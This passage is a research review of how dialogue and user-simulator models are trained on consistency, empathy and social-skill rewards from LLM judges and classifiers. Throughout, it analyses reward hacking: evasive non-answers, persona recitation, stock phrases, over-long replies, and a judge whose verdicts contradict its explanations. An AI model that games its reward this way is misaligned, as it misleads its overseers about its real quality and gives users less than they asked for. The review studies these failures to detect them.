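The judge's explanations suggest that these scores come from final verdicts that don't match the explanations, rather than from a preference for repetition. For three of the Napoleon lines, the explanation describes a contradiction with the student's background, but the judge never writes YES, the word for a contradiction, so the lines pass. For three of the Zeus student's lines, the explanation is approving but ends in YES, so those lines fail. Scoring the explanations instead of the final words would give Napoleon's student 0.4 and Zeus's student 1.0.

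In the three sample lessons, the recorded score conflicts with the judge's own explanation for 7 of 15 lines. The 30 sample lines from therapy and open conversation have no such conflicts. The phrasing of the question may be partly responsible, because when YES means a contradiction, a model that has just explained why a line fits may drift into answering "yes". This could explain why the therapy samples have no conflicts, since YES there means that the line is consistent. But YES means a contradiction in open conversation, which also has none, so phrasing can't be the whole cause.

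The judge can also penalise change that makes sense. Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour, brushes off the therapist four times, and all four lines pass. When the therapist keeps asking, he admits he is afraid that people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge fails this line as too vulnerable for Henry, though a trainee therapist might well see it as the first sign of progress. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their approach may "penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". A simulator trained on this score could learn to have Henry deflect for sixty lines, which would be in character only for a while.

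### Agreement with human raters

To validate the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues asked about thirty people to rate the consistency of lines on a six-point scale, and counted a rating of 4 or more as consistent. The raters saw both the persona and the conversation. On persona verdicts, the judge's agreement with the raters was 74.55% in open conversation, 88.18% in mental health and 90.00% in education. Since agreement was highest in education, the garbled verdicts in the sample lessons may be unrepresentative.

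However, the paper's tables and text report different averages. Across all three consistency scores, the tables give an average agreement between judge and humans of 80.03%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.552 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The text gives 76.73% and 0.400, as does the project page of Abdulhai and colleagues. The gap is wider for agreement among the human raters, with a kappa of 0.303 in the tables and 0.063 in the text. Both versions support the claim that the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But a kappa of 0.063 would mean that the raters barely agreed beyond chance, which would make them a poor standard for any judge.

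People rated 75 items, 30 of which came from the trained simulators. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the ratings corroborated the improvement, but give no separate numbers for those 30. The raters judged only consistency, so even perfect agreement between the judge and the raters wouldn't rule out evasion.

The agreement figures make the final scores hard to explain. The judge disagreed with people on 10% of verdicts about students, but it marked only 0.6% of the PPO student's lines as inconsistent. In open conversation, it disagreed on about 25% and marked 1.9% as inconsistent. If most disagreements were false alarms that were equally likely on every line, training could not have raised the scores this high. Most of the disagreements may instead have been inconsistencies that the judge missed, in which case the high scores partly reflect a lenient judge. Or false alarms may depend on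 the kind of line, and training may have moved the simulator towards lines that don't trigger them. Those lines might be vaguer, or they might just express the persona more plainly.

### Diversity, model size and length

Abdulhai and colleagues suspected a trade-off between diversity and consistency, and it appears in two of the three roles. Llama, the model they found more diverse, scored 0.619 for consistency in open conversation, against Mistral's 0.955, and 0.657 in mental health, against Mistral's 0.863. In education, however, Llama scored higher, with 0.824 against 0.728.

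High scores probably don't require bland replies. Without any consistency training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.974 in open conversation and 0.946 in education, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.989 and 0.973. Nobody measured how specific their lines were, but it seems unlikely that larger models get such scores mainly by having less to say. The small model was probably inconsistent partly because it lacked ability, which training could improve without teaching it to game the judge.

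In mental health, the larger models did not score higher than the small one. The larger Llama scored 0.639 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.459, while the small model scored 0.657 untrained and 0.904 after PPO. The larger models' scores come from a sample of only 30 conversations. Still, training on the reward improved the patient role's score in a way that neither larger models nor supervised fine-tuning did, so it is most important to know how the simulator reached its score in this role.

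Scoring lines against the persona probably avoided rewarding the model for simply copying earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues considered line-to-line scores less reliable on their own because they rose with length even as fit with the persona fell. In one of their sample conversations, Deborah, who lives in West Virginia, copies her partner's sentence about the parks of the Duluth area three times. A line-to-line check would probably pass the copies, but the persona check fails all three because they put her in the wrong place. The persona check doesn't penalize copying itself, so the copies might well have passed if the sentence hadn't named a place.

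### Quality ratings after training

Abdulhai and colleagues ran two further checks on the trained simulators. One used AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM compares answers to ordinary instructions. Adjusted for answer length, the PPO model's win rate was 22.49%, against 22.92% for the original Llama, so training did little harm to the model's general ability to follow instructions. The test doesn't involve holding a conversation in character, so the result is weak evidence about evasion.

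The other check is more relevant. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per role on eighteen qualities of dialogue, using a five-point scale that Abdulhai and colleagues converted into percentages. These are some of the results:

| Quality after PPO | Open conversation | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Persona quality | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Relevance | 80% | 75% | 60% |
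| Strategy variety | 68% | 70% | 50% |
| Adaptivity | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 55% | 35% |

The simulated patient speaks clearly but conveys little and hardly adapts to the therapist, as an evasive or formulaic simulator would. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the emotional nuance of therapy. The role could also lower them. A well-played Henry would tell the therapist very little and be slow to change, and an evaluator with general standards for good conversation might mark him down for that.

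The main problem is that there are no ratings for the untrained simulator. Without them, we can't tell whether training lowered informativeness to 35%, or by how much. The same evaluator could rate ten of the untrained simulator's conversations per role for very little money.

### Interviewing a trained simulator

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of persona agent in *PICon*, using a method borrowed from interrogation. One of these, which they call Consistent LLM, comes from the work of Abdulhai and colleagues. No one seems to have published a replication of the training itself.

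The interview starts with ten demographic questions about topics such as year of birth, children and religion. GPT-5 then asks 40 follow-up questions that build on the earlier answers, so someone who mentions a job may have to name the employer, then the manager, then the office. The interview ends by repeating the ten demographic questions. Another model picks out claims that a web search could verify, and Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluates the transcript. For comparison, 63 people took the same interview.

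Kim and colleagues designed their main score so that an agent can't do well by dodging. *Cooperativeness* is the share of turns with a substantive answer, and *non-contradiction* is the share of turns that don't conflict with anything the speaker said earlier. Internal consistency combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{IC} = \frac{2\, S_{\text{coop}}\, S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

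The result is low whenever either part is low. If Ruth gave a substantive answer to one question in ten and never contradicted herself, she would score 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 0.18.

The table shows the results for people and four of the agents. Coverage is the share of turns with at least one claim to look up on the web, and the retest score is the share of demographic answers that stayed the same.

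| | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Coverage | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

Judged only on non-contradiction, the trained simulator looks slightly better than people, but it gave a substantive answer in only a fifth of its turns. Kim and colleagues report that it and OpenCharacter often produced replies "entirely irrelevant to the question". One might expect this weakness from training on a reward that didn't account for the question.

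Even the 0.96 overstates consistency, because a turn that avoids the question counts as free of contradiction. About 4% of turns contained a contradiction, and about 20% contained a substantive answer. If only substantive answers can contradict anything, roughly one in five of them did, compared with about 7% for people. The estimate is rough because an irrelevant reply can also conflict with an earlier one.

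The simulator's answers also changed over time. When it was asked the demographic questions again, only 14% of its answers matched its earlier ones, even though those were still in the conversation. Some of the mismatches may again be evasion, because a reply that dodges the question doesn't match an earlier answer. But Kim and colleagues also found that the agents with low retest scores changed basic facts about themselves, such as a birth year that went from 1999 to 1944. A persona like Alex's includes an age and a job but nothing about religion or savings, so the simulator has to invent those facts and then remember them, and prompt-to-line training doesn't reward it for doing either.

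These results show that a simulator trained for consistency can be very evasive, but not that the consistency reward caused this, because Kim and colleagues didn't interview the untrained Llama model. Most of the rival systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model. OpenCharacter, which is also fine-tuned to play personas, was even less cooperative. Twin 2K 500, which uses Gemini with no persona training, answered only 38% of questions properly. Model size, fine-tuning in general and the persona format could all have contributed to the evasiveness.

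The interview was also very different from the simulator's training conversations, which were friendly chats, lessons and therapy sessions with reminders to keep each turn under two sentences. The interviewer instead makes demands such as "State the exact course code you taught last semester." The sample was also small, with only ten personas per agent. When Kim and colleagues drew new samples of personas, the 95% interval for the simulator's internal consistency ran from 0.09 to 0.53, which is wide but well below the human average of 0.90.

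Their description of the agents doesn't specify which of the three roles the tested simulator had learned. They looked for personas with a concrete age, job and region, which best fits the chat partners' life stories. If they did test a chat partner, the reward is less likely to have caused the evasiveness, since PPO added only 0.001 to that role's score after supervised fine-tuning. The simulator might instead have learned it by imitating tens of thousands of short, agreeable lines written by small models. Running the same interview on the untrained model, the fine-tuned model and the PPO model would show at which stage the answers disappeared.

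### Real improvement or partial gaming

The case for real improvement is strongest for plain contradictions. If a simulator says it comes from the wrong part of the country, the judge can detect the error, and the model can avoid it by following its prompt. PPO probably removed many such errors, and larger models reach high scores without being trained on the reward. The case for gaming rests on how the score works and on the low quality ratings for patients. The same 70-billion-parameter judge supplied both the reward and the final scores, so any habit that raised this judge's scores without improving consistency would look like progress in both training and evaluation. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of persona quality are the closest thing to a check by a held-out judge, but they have no baseline.

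A simulated patient that no longer announces after three turns that it is cured is more useful than one that does, even if it stays consistent partly by repeating its symptoms. The patient could plausibly have reached its score of 0.904 through restatements such as "I have imposter syndrome", but nobody has counted how often they occur.

A newer test could help to distinguish a simulator that acts on its persona from one that only restates it. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that self-consistency checks show only that surface details, such as a name, a job and stated facts, stay the same. In their test, the simulator first describes itself in an 18-item questionnaire covering six traits, including assertiveness and emotional volatility. It then chooses what to do in 30 situations and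 writes free answers to 18 prompts. Consistency is the correlation between the traits it claims and the traits it displays.

Zhang and colleagues tested four current models, including GLM-5.1 and gpt-oss-120b, none of them a simulator trained on a consistency reward. For well-known people and fictional characters, the correlation averaged 0.92 when the prompt stated the traits outright and 0.74 when the model received only raw dialogue, so models without this training can do more than repeat their prompts. A correlation can stay high even if every trait comes across only faintly, so Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter measure that requires the trait levels to match. Under this measure, the average for individual traits in the free answers for the same characters fell from 0.71 to 0.59. A simulator that had learned to recite its persona in general terms might do well on the questionnaire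 and poorly on the free answers. Running the test before and after PPO would show whether training widened that gap.

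## Earlier dialogue training with contradiction classifiers

Before LLM judges, researchers automated the consistency check with small classifiers that label a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The dialogue models they trained this way are weak by current standards, but several of the papers compare a model before and after training, or with parts of the reward removed, which shows what the reward changed.

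### What the classifiers learned

Welleck, Weston and colleagues built the dataset behind most of these classifiers in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). They started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers played characters described in a few sentences. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a triple, such as (I, have_pet, dog), and a matching rule linked lines of dialogue to the same triples. Two sentences with the same triple counted as an entailment. Changing "like" to "dislike", "short" to "tall" or three sisters to four produced a contradiction. The resulting dataset has 310,110 training pairs. *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on persona dialogue, still describes it as a basis for work on consistency.

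Half of the training pairs labeled neutral contain a line with no annotated fact, such as "how are you today?", but others contain a specific fact about another subject, such as six trips to Spain. Because both kinds get the same label, a classifier can't learn from the labels to tell an evasive reply from an informative one about something new.

Welleck and colleagues used the classifier to re-rank a dialogue model's candidate replies, not to train the model. They moved a candidate down the list if it contradicted the persona and didn't penalize neutral ones. When people chatted with the system, the share of lines they marked as contradictory fell from 25% to 16%, and the share marked as consistent with the persona rose from 27% to 35%. If no line received both marks, about half of the lines received neither, with or without re-ranking. Penalizing only contradictions didn't make this system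 more neutral, probably because it chose among ready-made replies and could usually find a specific one that didn't contradict the persona.

### Entailment minus contradiction, plus naturalness

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, turned the classifier into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$R = 0.4\,N(y) + 0.6\,\Big[\max_{f} P_{\text{entail}}(f,y) - \max_{f} P_{\text{contradict}}(f,y)\Big]$$

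The bracketed term uses only the persona fact that the reply *y* most clearly supports and the one it most clearly contradicts. Because it takes a maximum over facts rather than an average, Ruth gets the full consistency reward for mentioning her two dogs and nothing extra for adding that she is a retired nurse in Leeds. She still gains by mentioning one persona fact in every reply.

*N*(*y*) is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. Song and colleagues kept retraining this classifier on human replies and the dialogue model's latest output. If the model starts repeating a stock phrase, the retrained classifier can identify it as machine-written, and replies that use it then get a lower reward.

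They also trained a version without the naturalness term. The neutral shares below are what remains after subtracting the other two labels.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 74.7% | 12.1% | 0.082 |
| Consistency reward only | 17.1% | 75.7% | 7.2% | 0.052 |
| Consistency and naturalness | 19.1% | 75.4% | 5.6% | 0.128 |

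The consistency reward alone removed about 40% of the contradictions and barely changed the neutral share, but it cut the diversity of word pairs by 37%. The model became more formulaic but not noticeably more evasive. Adding the naturalness term more than restored the diversity and reduced contradictions further, so diversity and consistency didn't conflict in this experiment.

A third classifier, which played no part in the reward, assigned the labels in the table. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned the quirks of the classifier that rewarded it, although both classifiers were trained on the same dataset. A more accurate reward classifier didn't preserve diversity. With the consistency reward alone, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.064 with a classifier that was right on 81% of test pairs, and 0.052 with the one in the table, which was right on 89%.

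### Four sub-rewards

Mesgar and colleagues combined their persona term, the entailment reward described earlier, with three others:

$$R = 0.40\,R_{\text{persona}} + 0.16\,R_{\text{topic}} + 0.22\,R_{\text{fluency}} + 0.22\,R_{\text{non-repetition}}$$

The topic term measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the partner's last message. The fluency term rises with the probability that a language model trained on dialogue assigns to the reply. The last term penalizes words repeated within the reply. The weights were set by trying about thirty combinations and keeping the one whose replies shared the most words with human replies.

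The appendices describe models trained with the persona term as the whole reward. One model's persona included fixing airplanes for a living and liking vinyl records. Asked about hobbies, it mentioned the records and then said several times that it also fixed planes. When the partner replied "sounds cool", it brought up fixing airplanes again. Another model, whose only persona trait was that it liked hunting, answered a greeting by repeating the word "hunting". With the persona term alone, an average of 36% of the words in replies were repeats, compared with 10% with all four terms.

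In theory, a reply scores highest on this term by reciting every persona fact, but the airplane mechanic mostly repeated one. Replies were limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room to recite them all, and repeating one fact was presumably easier to learn.

The changes were much smaller with all four terms. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, first using the classifier's labels and then using labels from seven human judges who read 100 samples.

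| | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (people: "consistent") | 11.14% | 14.81% | 43.71% | 52.71% |
| Neutral | 87.04% | 83.43% | 38.58% | 33.29% |
| Contradiction | 1.82% | 1.75% | 17.71% | 14.00% |

The classifier counted 3.67 percentage points more entailments (the paper reports 3.41, which doesn't match its own percentages), 3.61 points fewer neutral labels, and only 0.07 points fewer contradictions. Word repetition fell from 9% to 7%. The reward therefore produced more statements about the persona, with no sign of a move towards evasion. Human judges found all three changes in the same direction but a larger fall in contradictions, of 3.71 points, though with 100 samples this may be partly chance.

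The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. The classifier's figures count pairs of a reply and a persona fact, so a reply that states one of five facts adds one entailment and four neutral pairs. With four or five facts per persona, the "after" figure means roughly two supported facts in every three replies, up from one in every two. Similarly, 1.82% of pairs could mean that about 8% of replies contradicted a fact, which is still only half the rate that people found. The human judges also counted conflicts with the earlier conversation, which the classifier never saw, and they could draw on common sense. Mesgar and colleagues give the example of a model that says it isn't married yet, although its persona mentions a husband.

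The human ratings are better evidence than the automatic labels, because the same classifier supplied both those labels and the persona reward. The ratings also show that training introduced new errors, since people found the trained model's reply contradictory in 15% of the cases where they had found the original model's reply consistent.

A milder form of recitation may have persisted despite the extra terms. In one published sample, the partner talks about exercise and cooking, and the trained model replies that it loves to cook and has two dogs. The paper presents this as a success because the persona includes two dogs.

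### Recitation without a classifier in the reward

In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) found recitation even though the model had no classifier whose mistakes it could exploit. They trained BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, on about 42,000 lines written by people. They scored a line +1 if it entailed a persona sentence and −1 if it contradicted one, using labels derived from human annotations. The training was offline, meaning that the model learned from this fixed set and never had its own replies scored.

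They compared two methods. GOLD weights each line by the model's current probability of producing it. VaRMI, their own method, gives every entailing line the same weight and applies the probability weighting only to contradictions. Thirty people chatted with each version and rated it from 1 to 5:

| | Persona consistency | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 3.66 | 3.18 |
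| GOLD | 4.23 | 2.72 |
| VaRMI | 3.99 | 3.35 |

The GOLD version was the most consistent but the worst to talk to. Several users complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead, and some said the conversation felt almost scripted. In one conversation it played a devout Catholic whose favourite food was pizza. When the user asked how often it went to confession, it said it went every time it ate pizza, and when the user asked what it was confessing, it said that it loved pizza so much.

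The choice of training data probably contributed. Shea and Yu discarded neutral lines, so only lines that expressed a persona fact earned a positive reward. GOLD's weighting may have made this worse by concentrating the reward on persona statements to which the model already assigned high probability. Consistent with this, GOLD made the entailing human lines less probable overall, while VaRMI made them more probable.

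VaRMI improved both ratings, so consistency can improve without lowering quality. But VaRMI didn't eliminate the habit. One VaRMI bot whose persona liked ice cream kept bringing it up while the user was talking about exercise. When the user told it to forget about ice cream and asked what colour to wear to a party, it asked what colour the ice cream was.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COSPLAY*, also saw a model recite its persona, but under a different reward. They wanted a chatbot that was curious about its partner, so they rewarded it when the next few turns mentioned concepts from both speakers' personas. They expected the model to ask questions that would get the partner to talk. Instead it ignored the partner and, in their words, "only rambles their persona information". A second score, for how well each turn followed from the one before, led the model to ask questions as intended.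 But with further training it put a question into almost every reply and its replies became less like human ones, so they stopped training early.

### Rewarding a model for not being dull

Some early work attacked empty replies directly. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started from a model that often answered "I don't know", a reply that fits almost any question. They had two copies of the model talk to each other and rewarded each turn for three qualities:

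- **Ease of answering.** A turn lost reward if a separate model was likely to respond to it with one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The penalty fell on the turn that invited the dull reply.
- **New information.** A turn lost reward if it resembled the same speaker's previous turn.
- **Coherence.** A turn gained reward if it was predictable from the conversation so far, and if the partner's last message was in turn predictable from it.

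Human judges preferred the resulting conversations to those of a strong earlier model in 72% of comparisons, and the earlier model's in 12%. For single replies, the split was nearly even, at 40% to 36%. The score for distinct word pairs rose from 0.031 to 0.041. Simulated conversations also lasted longer, at 4.48 turns instead of 3.40. This measure is partly circular, because a conversation ended when a speaker used a phrase from a list of dull phrases, and the reward discouraged the same kind of phrase.

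The remaining faults were ones the reward didn't penalize. The repetition penalty compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, and in some conversations the speakers fell into longer loops, where they kept asking each other's name and age. The model also tended to end its turns with a question. In one sample, the earlier model answers "What's your full name?" with "I have no idea", and the trained model answers "What's yours?", which is livelier but equally evasive. This model had no persona and no consistency reward, so the result is relevant here only as evidence about the remedy. Penalizing a list of known dull phrases can lead a model to a kind of evasion that isn't on the list.

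### Penalising contradictions alone

Song et al. and Mesgar et al. used consistency terms that give neutral replies no reward, so the lack of evasion in their experiments is weak evidence that models wouldn't evade under a judge that counts such replies as consistent.

A closer match is *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019). Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of examples marked as bad, here contradictions from the Dialogue NLI dataset, while ordinary training raises the probability of good ones, here both entailing and neutral sentences. The paper measures the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability.

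With a single sentence as context, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of neutral sentences rose only from 36.7 to 39.4. With a full conversation as context, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and neutral and entailing sentences both became about 10% easier to predict. The model had learned to avoid contradictions without developing a special preference for neutral lines. But these figures are for sentences that people wrote, so they don't show what the model would say when generating its own replies. Unlike reinforcement learning, the method never let the model discover and repeat its own high-scoring replies.

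### From small classifiers to LLM judges

Some of the failures probably occurred because the models of the time were weaker. A current model is unlikely to answer a greeting by repeating "hunting". The pizza conversation is better evidence of how current models might fail, since BlenderBot 3 wrote mostly fluent sentences and still recited its persona. A stronger model might do the same more subtly by steering each answer back to its listed traits, which word-repetition measures would miss.

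These reinforcement-learning objectives also lacked the KL penalty that is now common. Song and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human replies, which similarly restrains drift, but Mesgar and colleagues relied on the other reward terms.

Unlike these classifiers, an LLM judge can read a whole conversation, use common sense about husbands and marriage, and assess whether a reply answers the question if the developer asks it to. The early systems lacked these abilities, so they needed separate terms for topic and fluency, much as some current rewards combine several scores. But the abilities only help if the developer uses them. The judge that Abdulhai and colleagues used for training was given only the persona and one line, roughly the same information as a Dialogue NLI classifier. Such a judge would probably pass the confession answer if it were given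 only that answer and a persona that lists both Catholicism and pizza.

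## Conversational training on other judge scores

Researchers have also trained conversational models on scores for resemblance to a real reply, social skill, empathy and user approval. In the studies that reported changes in style, replies mostly became longer, more agreeable or more repetitive. In a few cases the models became evasive, usually when they lost reward for saying something but not for leaving it out.

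### Resemblance to a real reply

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short everyday conversations written by people, and split the training conversations at every turn to make 76,052 examples. For each example, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters generated 16 candidates for the next turn from the conversation so far.

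A judge of the same size then compared each candidate with the real reply and gave it two scores from 0 to 1. *Semantic similarity* measured whether the candidate had the same meaning and intent, and *information completeness* measured whether it contained everything relevant in the real reply. The reward was the sum of the two scores, and GRPO used it to update the model. In a second version, the model wrote some reasoning before each reply.

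The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. Gandhi and colleagues also measured the log-probability that each model assigned to real replies it hadn't trained on, where a number closer to zero is better. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
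|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | no wins |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | no wins |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as is usual, the untrained model gave each token of a real reply a typical probability of 2.8%. Training on the judge's score cut this to 1.2%, or 0.004% with reasoning. The human comparisons show that these models hadn't learned a good way of answering. The drop in probability alone wouldn't show this, because a model that always answered in one good way would also give other people's wordings a low probability.

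Gandhi and colleagues list the tricks that the models learned:

- monologues far longer than a normal turn
- repeated affirmation of what the other speaker had said
- clarifying questions that nobody needed
- several alternative replies in one turn, with the extra ones in brackets
- word-for-word copies of recent turns.

The completeness score probably explains much of this, because it measures whether a candidate includes the content of the real reply and has no penalty for extra content. Suppose someone says her cat has run away. The real reply might express hope that the cat will return (40% of the time), ask when it left (25%) or offer to help look for it (15%). A candidate that does only one of these matches the real reply at most 40% of the time, while one that does all three matches 80% of the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem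 with a model that writes critiques of answers. When that model was rewarded for recall, the share of the human critics' points that it covered, it produced far too many critiques.

The needless clarifying questions are evasive, and the copied turns are formulaic. Gandhi and colleagues don't count how often each behavior occurred, but they describe the typical failure as a long, over-accommodating reply.

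The judge was a small, weak model that was cheap to run. Before training, Gandhi and colleagues checked how well the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human ratings. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at above 0.5 for similarity and completeness, but at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, so they left intention and style out of the reward. As a result, the reward did not directly penalise unnatural style. The small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on 100 samples, but a check on ordinary replies doesn't establish how a judge will score the strange ones that appear after hundreds of updates. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training.

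The KL penalty did little to prevent reward hacking. The paper gives the penalty's coefficient as 0.001 in the text and 0.01 in a table of settings. Even at 0.01, if one reply scored 0.1 higher than another, the optimal policy would multiply its odds over the other by about 22,000. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of the simpler tricks, but the length reward led to new ones.

### Training on the likelihood of real replies

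The last two models in the table learned from the same conversations without a judge. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log *p*(*y* | *x*), the log-probability of the real reply *y* given the conversation *x*. Nothing scores the replies the model writes, so it can't gain reward from a monologue. The probabilities of all possible replies must also add up to 1, so a model that gives stock phrases high probability everywhere has less left for the real replies.

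This objective has no built-in preference for vague replies. Suppose people in Ruth's position answer a question vaguely 10% of the time, and the model predicts a vague answer with probability *q*. Considering only this choice, its average score is

$$0.1\log q + 0.9\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at *q* = 0.1. The model does best by being vague exactly as often as people are. In the earlier example of a consistency reward with unpredictable verdicts, the best share of vague replies was 69%.

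Adding reasoning takes another step, because the model samples its reasoning word by word and can't adjust it by the usual calculus. Gandhi and colleagues treat the reasoning *z* as a hidden variable and maximise a lower bound on the log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Training makes the real reply more probable after the sampled reasoning, and it reinforces reasoning that made the real reply more probable than other sampled reasoning did. Reasoning had made the judge-trained model worse, but it helped here. In one test conversation about a lost cat, the fine-tuned model asked where the cat had gone, although the owner had already answered that. The model with reasoning sympathised and mentioned a cat of its own.

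These two models were trained on log-probability, so that column favours them and the human comparisons are the fairer test. A win rate of 49.75% means people preferred the model's replies about as often as the real ones. The lead over ordinary fine-tuning is only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 conversations.

The method needs real replies from the kind of person the model plays, and such replies are scarce for patients and students. It also doesn't directly reward consistency. In Abdulhai and colleagues' persona experiments, fine-tuning alone lowered the simulated patient's consistency score, although that simulator imitated lines written by other models.

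### Social skill

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pursue private goals in conversations such as negotiations. The model first imitated conversations between copies of GPT-4o. GPT-4o then scored each turn of finished conversations on how much it had helped the speaker reach the goal, maintain the relationship and gain knowledge. A reward model learned to predict each turn's score from the conversation up to that point, and the researchers used its predictions as rewards to train the model with GRPO.

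The next table compares this model with one trained only through the imitation stage, one trained with an earlier method called Sotopia-π, and one rewarded only for reaching its goal. The goal scores come from a set of difficult scenarios.

| | Words per turn | Turns | Goal score (GPT-4o) | Goal score (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 37.2 | 14.4 | 6.76 | – |
| Sotopia-π | 35.5 | 10.8 | 6.84 | 5.41 |
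| Goal reward only | 51.8 | 19.4 | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| All three rewards | 76.5 | 19.6 | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Turns doubled in length between imitation and the final model. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the model hadn't collapsed into terse, templated replies. It rules out terseness, but a long reply can also follow a template, and they didn't measure how much wording the model reused.

They also argue that the higher scores aren't due to reward hacking. The final model beat the imitation model with five different conversation partners and under five different LLM evaluators, and people also gave it the highest goal score, which is good evidence of some real improvement. However, training on all three rewards instead of the goal reward alone raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09, while turns became 48% longer. The LLM evaluators may all favor longer replies.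 *RLAR* (2026) found that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards, though it tested general tasks, not conversation.

The final model was also worse at keeping secrets, which is close to the opposite of evasion. On the full set of scenarios, its secret-keeping score fell from −0.09 to −0.61, where 0 means that nothing leaked. The reward didn't include secret-keeping, but that doesn't fully explain the fall, because models trained on any one of the three rewards kept their secrets about as well as the imitation model did.

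### Empathy and counselling

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simulated user as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 plays a user with a persona, a problem and a hidden intention, and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score is the reward. Training with PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user. When the model was trained to reply without reasoning first, it reached 61.7.

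Praise and empathy became much more frequent in the model's replies, while advice remained rare. On a scale from −5 for solution-oriented replies to +5 for empathetic ones, the PPO model with reasoning started well below zero and reached +4.08. This style may be better for someone who wants comfort, but the reward doesn't measure whether a user has been helped or only pleased.

Wang and colleagues also saw something close to evasion. Models trained without reasoning tended to settle on "safe, generic replies" such as "I'm here for you", which, like Ruth's remark about pets, suits almost any conversation. They don't report how common such replies were. An LLM judge also rated the PPO model without reasoning highest of any version for practical, personalised suggestions, which suggests the opposite tendency. Only the prompt for the version without reasoning included instructions to keep replies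 brief and casual, which may have encouraged stock phrases.

The model with reasoning started with shorter replies than the model without it, and its replies grew longer later in training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it wasn't earning reward through length. But their training also included terms meant to keep output varied and control verbosity, so the result doesn't show what training on the emotion score alone would do.

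In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of formulaic replies. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write a counsellor's next reply. The reward came from a model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies, not from a prompted LLM judge. The reward rose over 200 training steps, but the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

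During training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run, another language model had identified 20 undesirable habits that the reward seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. By the end of training on the reward alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one of these habits. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. Penalising the habits during training reduced them.

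Quality declined mostly in how the model talked. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, MindEval's rating for problems typical of AI communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. As Baldo and colleagues point out, a single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that thousands of others start the same way, and an LLM judge of consistency would have the same limitation.

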